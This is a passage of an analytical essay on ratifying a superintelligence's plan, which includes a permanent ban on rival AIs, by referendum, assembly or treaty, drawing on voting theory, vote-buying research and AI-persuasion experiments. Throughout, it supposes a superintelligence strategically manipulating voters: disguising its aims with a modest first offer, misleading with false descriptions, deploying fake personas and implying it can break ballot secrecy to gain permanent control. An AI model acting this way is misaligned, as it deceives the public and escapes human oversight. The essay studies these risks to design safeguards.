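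Holding out can work if the proposer is unsure what voters will accept. A rejection suggests that they are hard to please, so the proposer asks for less next time. The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling durable goods. Customers who expect a lower price tomorrow won't pay today's price, so the monopolist competes with its own future offers.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) found a way for a proposer to escape this, which they call leapfrogging. On the scale used earlier, a plan of 0 leaves the superintelligence with no control of the world's affairs and a plan of 10 gives it everything it wants. Suppose it doesn't know whether the decisive voter is cautious, with an ideal of 4, or willing, with an ideal of 7. The cautious voter would accept up to 8 and the willing one up to 10. If the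 superintelligence asked for 10 and dropped to 8 after a no, the willing voter would also reject 10, because 8 is closer to her ideal.

So the superintelligence starts just below 4 instead. The cautious voter accepts, since the plan is close to her ideal and she would reject the next offer, 10. The willing voter slightly prefers 10, so she rejects the first plan. Her refusal reveals that she is willing, and the superintelligence can now insist on 10. This works better for it than offering 8 first if it thinks the voter is more than two-thirds likely to be willing. The strategy relies on voters being able to reject a plan for doing too little. A shopkeeper couldn't use it, because no customer rejects a price for being too low. A modest first plan would therefore be weak evidence that the superintelligence had modest aims.

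Groups have a further weakness if the proposer can see how each member voted. In Evdokimov's model, voters have private evidence about how much they would gain from a larger plan. If the result depends on two equally well-informed members, both with favourable evidence, they might do best to reject the plan together, so that the proposer thinks their evidence is unfavourable and asks for less. But each expects the other to vote yes. If only one votes no, the two votes cancel out as evidence, and the proposer offers the same plan again. Voting no alone would only delay the plan, so both vote yes. When evidence is almost perfect and delay does almost no harm, the proposer can get nearly everything it would have got by knowing the voters' preferences.

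Ali and colleagues point out that a committee can behave like its median member if the proposer sees only whether a plan passed. This is a reason to hold a secret ballot, and even to announce the result without the totals. But the losing side would want to see the totals before trusting the count, and a superintelligence could probably estimate them from what people wrote online.

Evdokimov also found an exception to the rule that higher thresholds limit the proposer. A higher threshold forces the proposer to offer a smaller plan after a rejection. A willing voter may find that smaller plan so inadequate that she accepts a larger one now. This happens only when one voter is much better informed than the others and voters' preferences vary moderately, so it doesn't overturn the general case for a supermajority.

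A limit on resubmission has a similar drawback. People vote honestly on the last plan because nothing can follow it, but they can no longer threaten to wait for a better one. In Evdokimov's model, a proposer restricted to a single offer sometimes does better than one who can revise it. The limit is most useful if the default is tolerable, since voters can then reject a bad final offer without serious harm.

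### Second votes in Ireland and a failed no in Greece

In June 2001 about 54% of Irish voters rejected the Nice treaty, which prepared the European Union for new members. The government obtained a declaration that the treaty would not affect Ireland's military neutrality, then held a second referendum in October 2002, in which about 63% voted yes. The number of no votes hardly changed, at about 530,000 each time, while yes votes rose from roughly 450,000 to 900,000. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from people who had not voted the first time, rather than from opponents who had held out for better terms.

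The Lisbon treaty, which reformed the EU's institutions, is better evidence of holding out for better terms. About 53% of Irish voters rejected it in June 2008. In a Eurobarometer survey soon afterwards, roughly three quarters of those who had voted no thought the result would allow their government to negotiate exceptions. EU leaders then agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission, and gave Ireland guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. In October 2009, 67% voted yes, and the number of no votes fell by more than a quarter of a million. The treaty's text was the same, but Ireland had gone into a deep recession, which made the risk of isolation in Europe more frightening. The concessions and the fear of isolation both favoured a yes, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

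Ireland could bargain because neither treaty could take effect until every member state ratified it. Greece had much less power in July 2015 because it needed an agreement more urgently than its creditors did. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras asked voters to reject the creditors' terms for further loans, telling them that a no would strengthen his position in the talks. About 61% voted no, although the banks had been closed for a week and people could withdraw only €60 a day. Eight days later, Tsipras accepted terms that many Greeks considered harsher. Some people had voted no because they opposed austerity under any terms, but those who hoped for a better offer didn't get one.

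Voters on the ageing plan would have Ireland's advantage if the superintelligence really couldn't act without their approval. But they would also have Greece's disadvantage, because many of them would die waiting, while the superintelligence could wait for a century.

Unlimited resubmission would also favour the superintelligence in a simpler way, because a rejected plan could be put to the vote again until it passed, and approval would be final. If each vote independently has a 20% chance of passing the plan, the chance that it passes at least once is 49% in three votes and 89% in ten. A limit on resubmission reduces this advantage as well as the temptation to hold out. Organisers could also refuse to hold a second vote unless the plan had changed substantially, though somebody other than the superintelligence would have to judge whether it had.

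### Voting as if one vote decided everything

The argument for honest voting also fails when people want the same thing but have different information. Suppose all six scientists on a panel want to approve the ageing treatment if it is more likely to be safe than unsafe. Before any tests, the chances are even. Each scientist runs a separate test that is right 70% of the time, and they vote without comparing results. The treatment needs all six votes.

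One scientist gets a bad result. On that evidence alone, the treatment has only a 30% chance of being safe, so her honest vote is no. But her vote changes the outcome only if the other five vote yes. In that case, if they vote honestly, all five had good results. Her bad result cancels one of those, and the remaining four make the odds of safety (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so she should vote yes.

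Everyone else with a bad result can reason in the same way. If they all voted yes whatever their tests found, though, their votes would tell her nothing, and she should go back to voting no. The balance lies in between. Let *s* be the probability that a scientist votes yes after a bad result. Each scientist then votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the treatment is safe and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if it isn't. A scientist with a bad result has no reason to prefer either vote when

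0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)⁵ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)⁵.

The left side applies to a safe treatment and the right side to an unsafe one. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.65, so the scientists override a bad result about two times in three.

| Votes needed | How the scientists vote | Chance of approving an unsafe treatment | Chance of rejecting a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | Honestly | 7% | 26% |
| All six | Honestly | Under 0.1% | 88% |
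| All six | As if pivotal | 19% | 48% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, derived this result for juries, where an unsafe treatment corresponds to an innocent defendant. In this example, unanimity produces more wrong approvals than a four-vote rule, even though it is meant to prevent them, and more wrong rejections as well. With these numbers, the chance of approving an unsafe treatment under unanimity rises from 14% with three members towards 23% as the panel grows.

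Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Players in groups of three or six tried to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each player privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity, and some could take a straw poll first. Under unanimity, many players voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own ball indicated innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

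However, the groups did better than predicted, making fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. In groups of six without a straw poll, players overrode their own evidence a little under half the time, rather than the predicted 65%. Using that lower rate in the formula cuts wrong approvals from 19% to about 7%. The experiment supports the idea that some people reason as if their vote were pivotal, but not the claim that unanimity makes wrong approvals more common in practice.

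Real panels also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials (when a jury can't agree on a verdict) to the model. If the six scientists want the same thing, they can announce their results, count the good ones and vote together, so unanimity does little harm. But a scientist whose husband is dying might keep a bad result to herself. Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

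Few people in a worldwide electorate would reason this way, because hardly anyone expects to cast the deciding vote. The problem matters more for an expert panel or the board of an international agency. Such a body should publish its members' test results before it votes, and should not require unanimity just to guard against a dangerous plan.

One version of the argument does apply to ordinary voters. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), an earlier article by the same two theorists, argues that someone who knows little may do better to abstain, even if voting is no burden to her. If better-informed voters share her aims, her vote may change the result only by cancelling out one of theirs. Abstaining does no harm if only the votes cast are counted, but it could defeat the plan if the rules require a minimum turnout.

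### Staying at home to defeat a plan

A turnout quorum makes a vote valid only if enough people take part, so voting against a plan can help it pass. Suppose at least half the electorate must vote. Supporters of the ageing plan make up 45% of the electorate and opponents 30%, while the other 25% never vote. If all the opponents vote, turnout is 75% and the plan passes by 45 to 30. If they all stay at home, turnout is 45% and the plan fails. If just one in six of them votes no, their votes raise turnout to 50% and the plan passes by 45 to 5.

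Italy held a referendum under this rule in June 2005, on repealing parts of a restrictive law on assisted reproduction. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged Catholics not to vote. Between 77% and 89% of those who voted supported repeal on each of the four questions, but turnout was only about 26%, so the law stayed in force. The boycott was only one reason for the low turnout. Every Italian referendum of this kind since 1997 had failed to reach the quorum, partly because many people had lost interest in them. That made a boycott easier, since people who stayed home out of indifference also helped keep turnout below the quorum.

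A boycott also weakens the secret ballot. If one side stays home, neighbours can guess how anyone they see at the polling station will vote.

In a worldwide vote, governments could impose a boycott on their citizens. If China and India, which have just over a third of the world's population, kept their polling stations closed and 70% of adults everywhere else voted, worldwide turnout would be only about 45%. Under a 50% quorum, the two governments could then defeat the ageing plan even though none of their citizens had voted against it.

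Without a quorum, opponents have no reason to boycott the vote, but a small, keen minority could approve a permanent ban while everyone else ignores it. Organisers could instead require yes votes from a fixed share of the electorate, so that voting no could never help the plan pass. Britain used such a rule in its 1979 referendum on creating a Scottish assembly. About 52% of voters said yes, but they made up only 33% of the electorate, short of the required 40%. Opponents of the assembly had no need to stay at home, although anyone who did still made approval harder. The rule seems too strict for a reform that a later parliament could repeal. It is easier to defend for an irreversible ban, because someone who ignores the vote hasn't agreed to live under an AI without rivals.

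### Voting for other reasons

People who care about more than the result may also vote against their own view of the plan. In a town where everyone has an elderly relative waiting for the treatment, a woman who fears the ban might vote yes to avoid her neighbours' anger. A secret ballot protects her and makes it harder for anyone who buys votes to check how people voted. It can't stop people from using their votes to punish a politician.

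In December 2016 Italians voted on a plan by Prime Minister Matteo Renzi to shrink the Senate and remove most of its powers. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost. Early polls had put his reform ahead, but about 59% voted no, and he resigned. His promise gave opponents from the populist Five Star Movement to Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right a common reason to vote no, though they agreed on little else. Some voters objected to the reform itself, particularly to the power it would give future governments. But a voter who liked the reform and wanted Renzi gone had to decide which mattered more to her. If she sensibly voted no because she cared more about removing him, her vote would have wrongly suggested that she opposed the reform.

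Researchers disagree about how much people's opinions of their government affect their votes in EU referendums. Franklin, van der Eijk and Marsh argued in *Referendum Outcomes and Trust in Government* (1995) that the popularity of national governments influenced the votes on the Maastricht treaty, which created the EU. Garry, Marsh and Sinnott found in *'Second-order' versus 'Issue-voting' Effects in EU Referendums* (2005) that Irish voters' views on European issues mattered more than their opinion of the government in both referendums on the Nice treaty, especially the second. The second campaign was more intense, which fits Sara Hobolt's argument in *Europe in Question* (2009) that people rely more on their views of Europe when they have more information about what is at stake.

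Protest voting should therefore be less common in a vote on ageing and death than in one on the composition of a senate. National grievances would partly cancel out in a worldwide vote, because some governments would be popular and others not. Resentment of the company that built the superintelligence would not cancel out, since it would be the same company everywhere. Governments could reduce protest voting by not holding the vote on the day of an election, and leaders could refuse to stake their jobs on the result.

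Voters are most tempted to cast a protest vote when the result looks certain, because their vote then seems unlikely to change it. Suppose 55% of voters want the ageing plan and expect it to pass easily. If one in ten of them votes no to annoy the company, support falls to 49.5% and the plan fails. Reliable polls showing a close race would discourage protest votes, though polls showing a comfortable lead could encourage them.

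## Who could buy, steer or persuade the voters?

Protest voters at least decide for themselves how to vote. A vote can also go wrong because someone has bought the voters, controlled what they heard or persuaded them. Capture occurs when an interest controls a deciding body that was meant to check it.

Several parties might capture a vote on the ageing plan. The company that built the superintelligence, or the state where it is based, could gain enormously from the plan's permanent ban on rival AIs. Rival companies, which the ban would close down, have just as much reason to buy a rejection. The organisers may have less at stake, but they choose the date, the wording and often the witnesses. The superintelligence wrote the plan, presumably aims to get it approved, and could talk to every voter separately.

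### Five votes for almost nothing

It seems obvious that five people must cost more to bribe than one. They can cost far less, as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó found in *Bribing Voters* (2004), which a journal published in 2007. Suppose five committee members each lose 1 if the plan passes, and three votes are enough to pass it. The company promises each member 0.01 for voting yes, or 1.1 if her yes vote turns out to be pivotal. Each member then compares these results:

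| How many of the other four vote yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the plan fails anyway) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two (her vote decides) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Three or four (the plan passes anyway) | −1 | −0.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five members vote yes. Only three votes are needed, so no single vote is pivotal, and the company pays 0.05 in total. Together, the members lose 5 on a plan they all opposed.

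A single judge is always pivotal, so the company would have to pay the judge 1.1. If approval had to be unanimous, all five yes votes would be pivotal and the company would have to pay 5.5 in total. The scheme still works under any lower threshold, such as four votes, because five yes votes leave nobody pivotal. Talking beforehand doesn't help the members, because each does better by breaking a promise to vote no. They would need an enforceable agreement, such as one that imposes a large fine for voting yes.

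The near-zero price depends on some generous assumptions: members trust a briber to keep an illegal promise, the company has 3.3 available in case exactly three people vote yes, and no rival offers to pay for no votes. Most importantly, many people would hate to vote against their conscience even if it made no difference to the result. If each member needs 0.5 to make up for that, the company has to pay it to all five, and the price rises to about 2.5.

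Even so, a vote that probably won't decide the outcome is cheap to buy. In the earlier example of a worldwide ballot, choosing correctly was worth one cent to a selfish voter, so she would sell her vote for two cents.

A briber can exploit this without any special promise about pivotal votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives an example with three members, each of whose loss from approval is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Paying each member slightly more than 8/27, or about 0.89 in total, guarantees approval. Buying only two of them could cost 2, because each would know that her vote was needed. The paper applies this to Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted of jury tampering in 1964, who, according to a witness, seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A rumour that the vote on the ageing plan was already fixed would similarly make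 voters cheaper to bribe.

### What a secret ballot prevents

To pay for pivotal votes, the company has to see how each member voted, which a secret ballot prevents. It could still promise three members 1.1 each if the plan passes, however they vote. Those three would then want it to pass, but the company would have to pay 3.3 in total. Promising the same to a majority would cost about 56 (51 × 1.1) in an assembly of 101, and about 2.75 billion times what each voter stood to lose in an electorate of five billion. With a secret ballot, a larger body is therefore more expensive to bribe, unless the plan itself rewards a majority at the expense of everyone else.

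Voters also have to believe that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that politicians can weaken this belief just by offering to buy votes. A superintelligence could go further and tell a voter that it would work out her choice from her messages and the way she talked afterwards, and she would have no way of knowing whether this was true.

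Secret voting is harder to defend when the voters represent other people. Dal Bó concludes that representatives should vote in public if they strongly fear losing their posts and the people they represent can recognise a bad vote. Otherwise, secrecy is safer. Members of a citizens' assembly answer to nobody who could dismiss them, so they should vote in secret, while an ambassador should usually vote in public. But Dal Bó warns that when votes are public, a briber may reward the representative's constituents, who won't punish a vote that brought them money.

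### Aid to members of the Security Council

Governments seem to buy votes at the UN. The ten Security Council members without a veto are elected for two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used data from 1946 to 2001 to measure how aid to developing countries changed when they joined the Council. On average, American aid rose by 59%. The increase was nearly 170% in the years when the New York Times mentioned the Council most, and about zero in the years with the fewest mentions.

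Aid rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back when it left, which makes innocent explanations less likely. Donors who gave more because they had learned more about the country's needs would probably have kept giving. Aid from UN agencies rose by only 8% on average, which could be chance, but by about 53% in the busiest years. Much of the effect came through the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence.

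This doesn't establish that members voted differently in return. For *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018) therefore collected 36,460 votes on 2,524 proposed resolutions. Elected members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger IMF loans than other countries, while those that voted against it did not. Friendly governments tended to receive direct aid and less friendly ones IMF loans, which American voters were less likely to notice or blame on their own government. The pattern was similar for France and Britain but not for China or Russia. Some of the rewarded governments would have voted with Washington anyway, so the number of votes that money changed is unknown.

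The sums are small. The average country in Kuziemko and Werker's data received about $26 million a year from the United States, so an extra 59% is roughly $16 million. At that price, buying the 129 votes needed for two thirds of the General Assembly would cost about $2 billion a year. Governments would surely demand more for accepting a permanent ban on rival AIs, but a government that sells its vote keeps the payment while its citizens bear most of the loss.

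Threats can work as well as rewards. Yemen lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

### Money in ballot campaigns

It is illegal to pay Californians for their votes, but companies can spend as much as they like on persuading them. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms put $200 million into Proposition 22, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). The measure, which the companies sponsored, exempted them from a state law that would have given their drivers full employment benefits. Their opponents raised about a tenth as much, and about 59% of voters approved the measure. It also required a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature to amend it. The superintelligence's builders might likewise hope to sponsor the text of the ban, pay for the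 campaign and make the result hard to change.

The side that spends the most doesn't always win. California's insurers outspent everyone in 1988, but voters passed Ralph Nader's measure and rejected theirs. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. If this held for the ageing plan, rivals threatened by the ban would get more for their money than the company that wanted it. The effect of spending is also hard to measure, because campaigns spend most when they expect a close result.

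California's November 2026 election illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of campaign spending. Donors gave more than $1 billion to the state's ballot campaigns, a record according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). Over half went to opposing Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, and to supporting two measures meant to cancel it. Opponents outspent supporters ten to one, and 52% of voters rejected the tax, as Boston 25 News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports.

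In Riquelmy's *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, the political scientist James Adams doubted that the advertising had defeated the measure. He attributed the defeat to divisions among Democrats, whose governor opposed the tax. The two cancelling measures troubled him more. He thought their supporters had carefully disguised what they were for, and he wasn't sure how to vote on them himself. Voters narrowly passed one, which bans future taxes on financial assets.

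Money can also affect which questions reach the ballot. In late 2025 the charity Common Sense Media proposed a California measure to protect children from chatbots, and OpenAI responded with a milder one. Under both texts, the measure with more yes votes would prevail. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to thwart the stricter measure. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals and dropped, among other things, a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the joint campaign, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

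Alexander Oldham, who proposed two other AI measures, had no such bargaining power. He wanted new state bodies to hold AI companies to their commitments, but withdrew his proposals because of what he called threats and intimidation, mainly from OpenAI. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had asked the state's campaign regulator to investigate his links to the technology industry. His stepsister worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which he said was a coincidence. OpenAI could reasonably ask who was behind the measures, but such an inquiry may frighten a private citizen without lawyers into giving up.

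Companies can also lobby lawmakers. That August, California's legislature passed a bill on children and chatbots, and OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor about it shortly before, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). At least in California anyone may propose an alternative, whereas under ratification only the superintelligence could.

### Who chooses the witnesses?

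Members of a citizens' assembly depend on the organisers for nearly everything they hear, so the organisers could steer them without an advertising campaign. In 2007 the British government, which already favoured new nuclear power stations, paid a research firm to hold discussion events for about a thousand members of the public. Greenpeace complained that the firm's material was slanted. The following year the market research industry's standards board upheld part of the complaint, finding that some of the information was misleading or unbalanced and could have led people towards a particular answer.

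Disputes over who should speak to a citizens' assembly are often hard to settle. Anti-abortion campaigners objected to the choice of speakers at Ireland's assembly on abortion, including one from a British abortion provider. People disagree about whether a doctor from such an organisation is an expert or a campaigner. The later referendum is some evidence that the programme wasn't heavily slanted. The share of voters who chose repeal was close to the share of assembly members who had supported allowing abortion for any reason, and a heavy slant would probably have left a wider gap, although the two questions weren't the same.

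Organisers can also influence a result by how they divide up the subject. The French climate convention split its members into groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. No group dealt directly with electricity generation, and nuclear power, which supplies most of France's electricity, received little attention. The organisers of an assembly on the ageing plan might set up groups on medicine, pensions and family life, then leave the ban on rivals for the last afternoon. They could defend each decision, and might not have meant any harm.

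Giving supporters and opponents equal control over the witnesses, as South Korea partly did, would limit this power. But somebody still has to decide who counts as an opponent. If the organisers chose opponents who objected only to the treatment's price, members might hear a fierce debate in which nobody challenged the ban.

### Machines that out-argue professionals

Good persuaders used to be scarce. If campaigners spent 14 minutes with each of five billion voters, the conversations alone would occupy more than half a million people full-time for a year. An AI could hold millions of these conversations at once, and AI is now more persuasive than people who persuade for a living.

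*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

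| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the comparison group | AI's further advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

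The AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. This is worrying for a vote on the ageing plan, because an honest opponent with a few good objections might lose to an AI that gives many bad arguments.

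In a final experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Persuasion can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

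Experiments from 2025 found much the same in the short term. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to an AI about the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The AI also had large effects on Massachusetts residents' views of a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

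*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Hackenburg and others, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Between 36% and 42% of the models' persuasive effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it more convincing but generally less accurate.

These results suggest that it is hard to change Americans' views of a famous candidate and easier to change their views of an unfamiliar policy. A plan to end ageing would be unfamiliar to everyone at first, but after a year of argument people's opinions of it might be as settled as their opinions of Trump.

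### Thousands of invented neighbours

In those experiments, each person talked to one partner, but an AI might also influence people by pretending to be a crowd. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI with secret backers drafts a popular initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants. The AI directs volunteers to likely supporters until there are enough signatures for a vote. Then it floods thousands of online forums with posts in the local dialect from invented mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers. A fake recording of a political leader backing the initiative spreads before anyone can expose it, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote.

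This is fiction, and the 58% isn't an estimate. Altman calls it plausible and says there were similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit vote, but convincing AI-generated text hardly existed then. The individual steps are more credible than the result. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Some were written as if by a trauma counsellor or a victim of abuse. According to a draft of the results, the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but after a public outcry the researchers didn't publish it. Unlike most voters, the forum's users had also invited people to argue with them.

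Fake supporters could do particular damage to a vote on the ageing plan because voters need other people's judgement on matters they can't assess themselves. A voter who sees ten thousand apparent nurses supporting the plan might reasonably take it more seriously. Once she learns that many were fake, she may stop believing real nurses too. Altman suggests labelling AI-generated political content and punishing those who run fake campaigns. Punishment might deter a company, but a fine would be little threat to a superintelligence that had just won permanent control.

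### Why real campaigns move so few people

The experiments paid people for their attention, but outside them most people ignore most political messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on American political advertisements and found that seeing one changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point on average. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls and other contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found larger effects in ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

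Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well. A rough calculation shows how much. If a tenth of voters had one conversation with the AI on the day before the vote, and each moved by 12.9 points, average agreement would rise by about 1.3 points. If they had it ten months earlier, the rise would be about 0.2. If everyone asked the AI about the plan in the final week, it could be close to 13. (Points of agreement aren't votes, but Austria's nuclear vote would have gone the other way if about half a percent of voters had changed sides.)

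The counter-evidence is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Canvassers and advertisers have to interrupt people, whereas hundreds of millions already choose to talk to chatbots every week. If a superintelligence also gave medical advice and helped with homework, it could mention the ageing plan whenever the subject came up. Repeated conversations might prevent the effect from fading, though no experiment has tested this. The results also don't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be. It might be far more persuasive than current models, or not much more because people are stubborn and have limited attention.

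If both sides used persuasive AI, the effects could cancel out, and cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a rich company. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever supplies the AI could decide which positions it argues for. An opposition campaign that rented its AI from the company behind the plan would have little chance, because the company could stop the AI from arguing against the plan.

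### Which body is hardest to capture?

Each body is vulnerable in a different way. The prices below use the earlier example, in which each voter loses 1 if the plan passes and accepts a payment of 1.1 to allow it.

| Who decides | Price of approval | Who can reach the voters | What organisers control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.1 | Almost nobody, if isolated | Everything the judge sees |
| Assembly of 101, secret ballot | About 56 | Few outsiders, if isolated | Witnesses, topics and timetable |
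| 193 states, voting publicly | Almost nothing in theory | Other governments and companies | Agenda and wording |
| Five billion voters, secret ballot | About 2.75 billion | Anyone, including the superintelligence | Question, date and count |

A large electorate is therefore the best protection against a company that has money but is no better than others at persuading people. It offers little protection against a superintelligence, which could talk to the five-billionth voter almost as easily as to the first. A higher threshold for approval would make approval more expensive to buy but rejection cheaper. When a single deputy could end a session of Poland's parliament, foreign powers could often end one by paying just one deputy.

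Organisers could keep an assembly away from advertisements, chatbots and fake personas posing as neighbours for months, as judges sometimes isolate juries. But then only the organisers could tell members that the programme was slanted. Publishing the whole programme would let outsiders complain, but their complaints would have to reach the members, and letting them through could also let in lies.

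Choosing the members as late as possible would make bribery harder without giving the organisers any more power. From 1268 until 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating lotteries and elections. One lottery picked thirty councillors, a second cut them to nine, the nine elected forty, and further rounds followed until a group of forty-one chose the doge. This made it hard for families to know whom to bribe. Organisers could similarly invite a thousand people to hear the evidence and wait until the last morning to draw the 101 who will vote.

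Holding an assembly before a referendum would force a briber or a biased organiser to succeed twice. If a company had a 20% chance of capturing the assembly and an independent 20% chance of capturing the electorate, it would have only a 4% chance of capturing both. The chances wouldn't be independent for a superintelligence that could mislead both bodies with the same false description of its plan.

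Isolating the members also can't shield them from the plan itself, because they have to read it. A superintelligence that knew who the members were could choose every sentence to persuade them. Organisers could make the superintelligence answer a fixed list of questions at a fixed length, and give opponents the same space. The experiment in which an AI lost its advantage when limited to human speed and length gives some support to that rule, though that AI was far from superintelligent.

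## Is there time for a vote?

An assembly that orders its own tests, followed by a referendum, could easily take two years. About 170,000 people die every day, and the ageing plan would save many of them. The delay would also give other developers time to finish a rival system, perhaps one that nobody gets to vote on.

### From the question to the answer

| Procedure | Time taken | Where it stands |
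|---|---|---|
| Swiss optional referendum, on electronic identity cards | 9 months, from parliament's decision in December 2024 to the vote in September 2025 | Approved by 50.4% |
| British referendum, on leaving the EU | 13 months, from the bill in May 2015 to the vote in June 2016 | Britain left in 2020 |
| Irish assembly and referendum, on abortion | 19 months, from the first meeting in October 2016 to the vote in May 2018 | In force |
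| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Under 3 years to adopt, from January 1994 to September 1996 | Not in force after 30 years |
| High Seas Treaty | About 19 years to adopt, from 2004 to June 2023 | In force since January 2026 |
| Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Under 4 years to adopt, from December 2021 to May 2025 | Not yet open for ratification |

Preparation takes up much of the time needed for a national vote. Swiss citizens have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures against a new law, and the government then schedules the vote for one of up to four voting days a year. British law allows about ten weeks to choose the official campaigns and to campaign, but parliament must first pass an act for each referendum. In 2018 the Constitution Unit at University College London estimated that a second Brexit vote would take at least 22 weeks.

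A government in a hurry can hold a vote much faster. Greece voted on its creditors' terms in 2015 only eight days after Tsipras called the referendum, which left voters little time to study them. A worldwide ballot would probably be slower, since voting in India's 2024 election alone took six weeks.

Treaties take longer mainly because governments have to agree on the text. *Why the High Seas Treaty is a Landmark Moment* (E-International Relations, 2025) dates the first preparations for the treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, to 2004. Governments adopted it after nearly two decades of negotiations, according to *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (allAfrica). A vote on the ageing plan would skip the negotiations because nobody could amend the text.

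Ratification alone can take years. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 countries to ratify it before it could take effect, and High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* records that it reached 60 just under two years after it opened for signature. Its members will hold their first conference in January 2027, a year after the treaty took effect. They will have to settle basic matters such as where to put the secretariat, as allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* explains.

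Sixty countries might be enough to start protecting the oceans, but a ban on rival AIs would fail if one capable country stayed out. The Test Ban Treaty addresses this problem by taking effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

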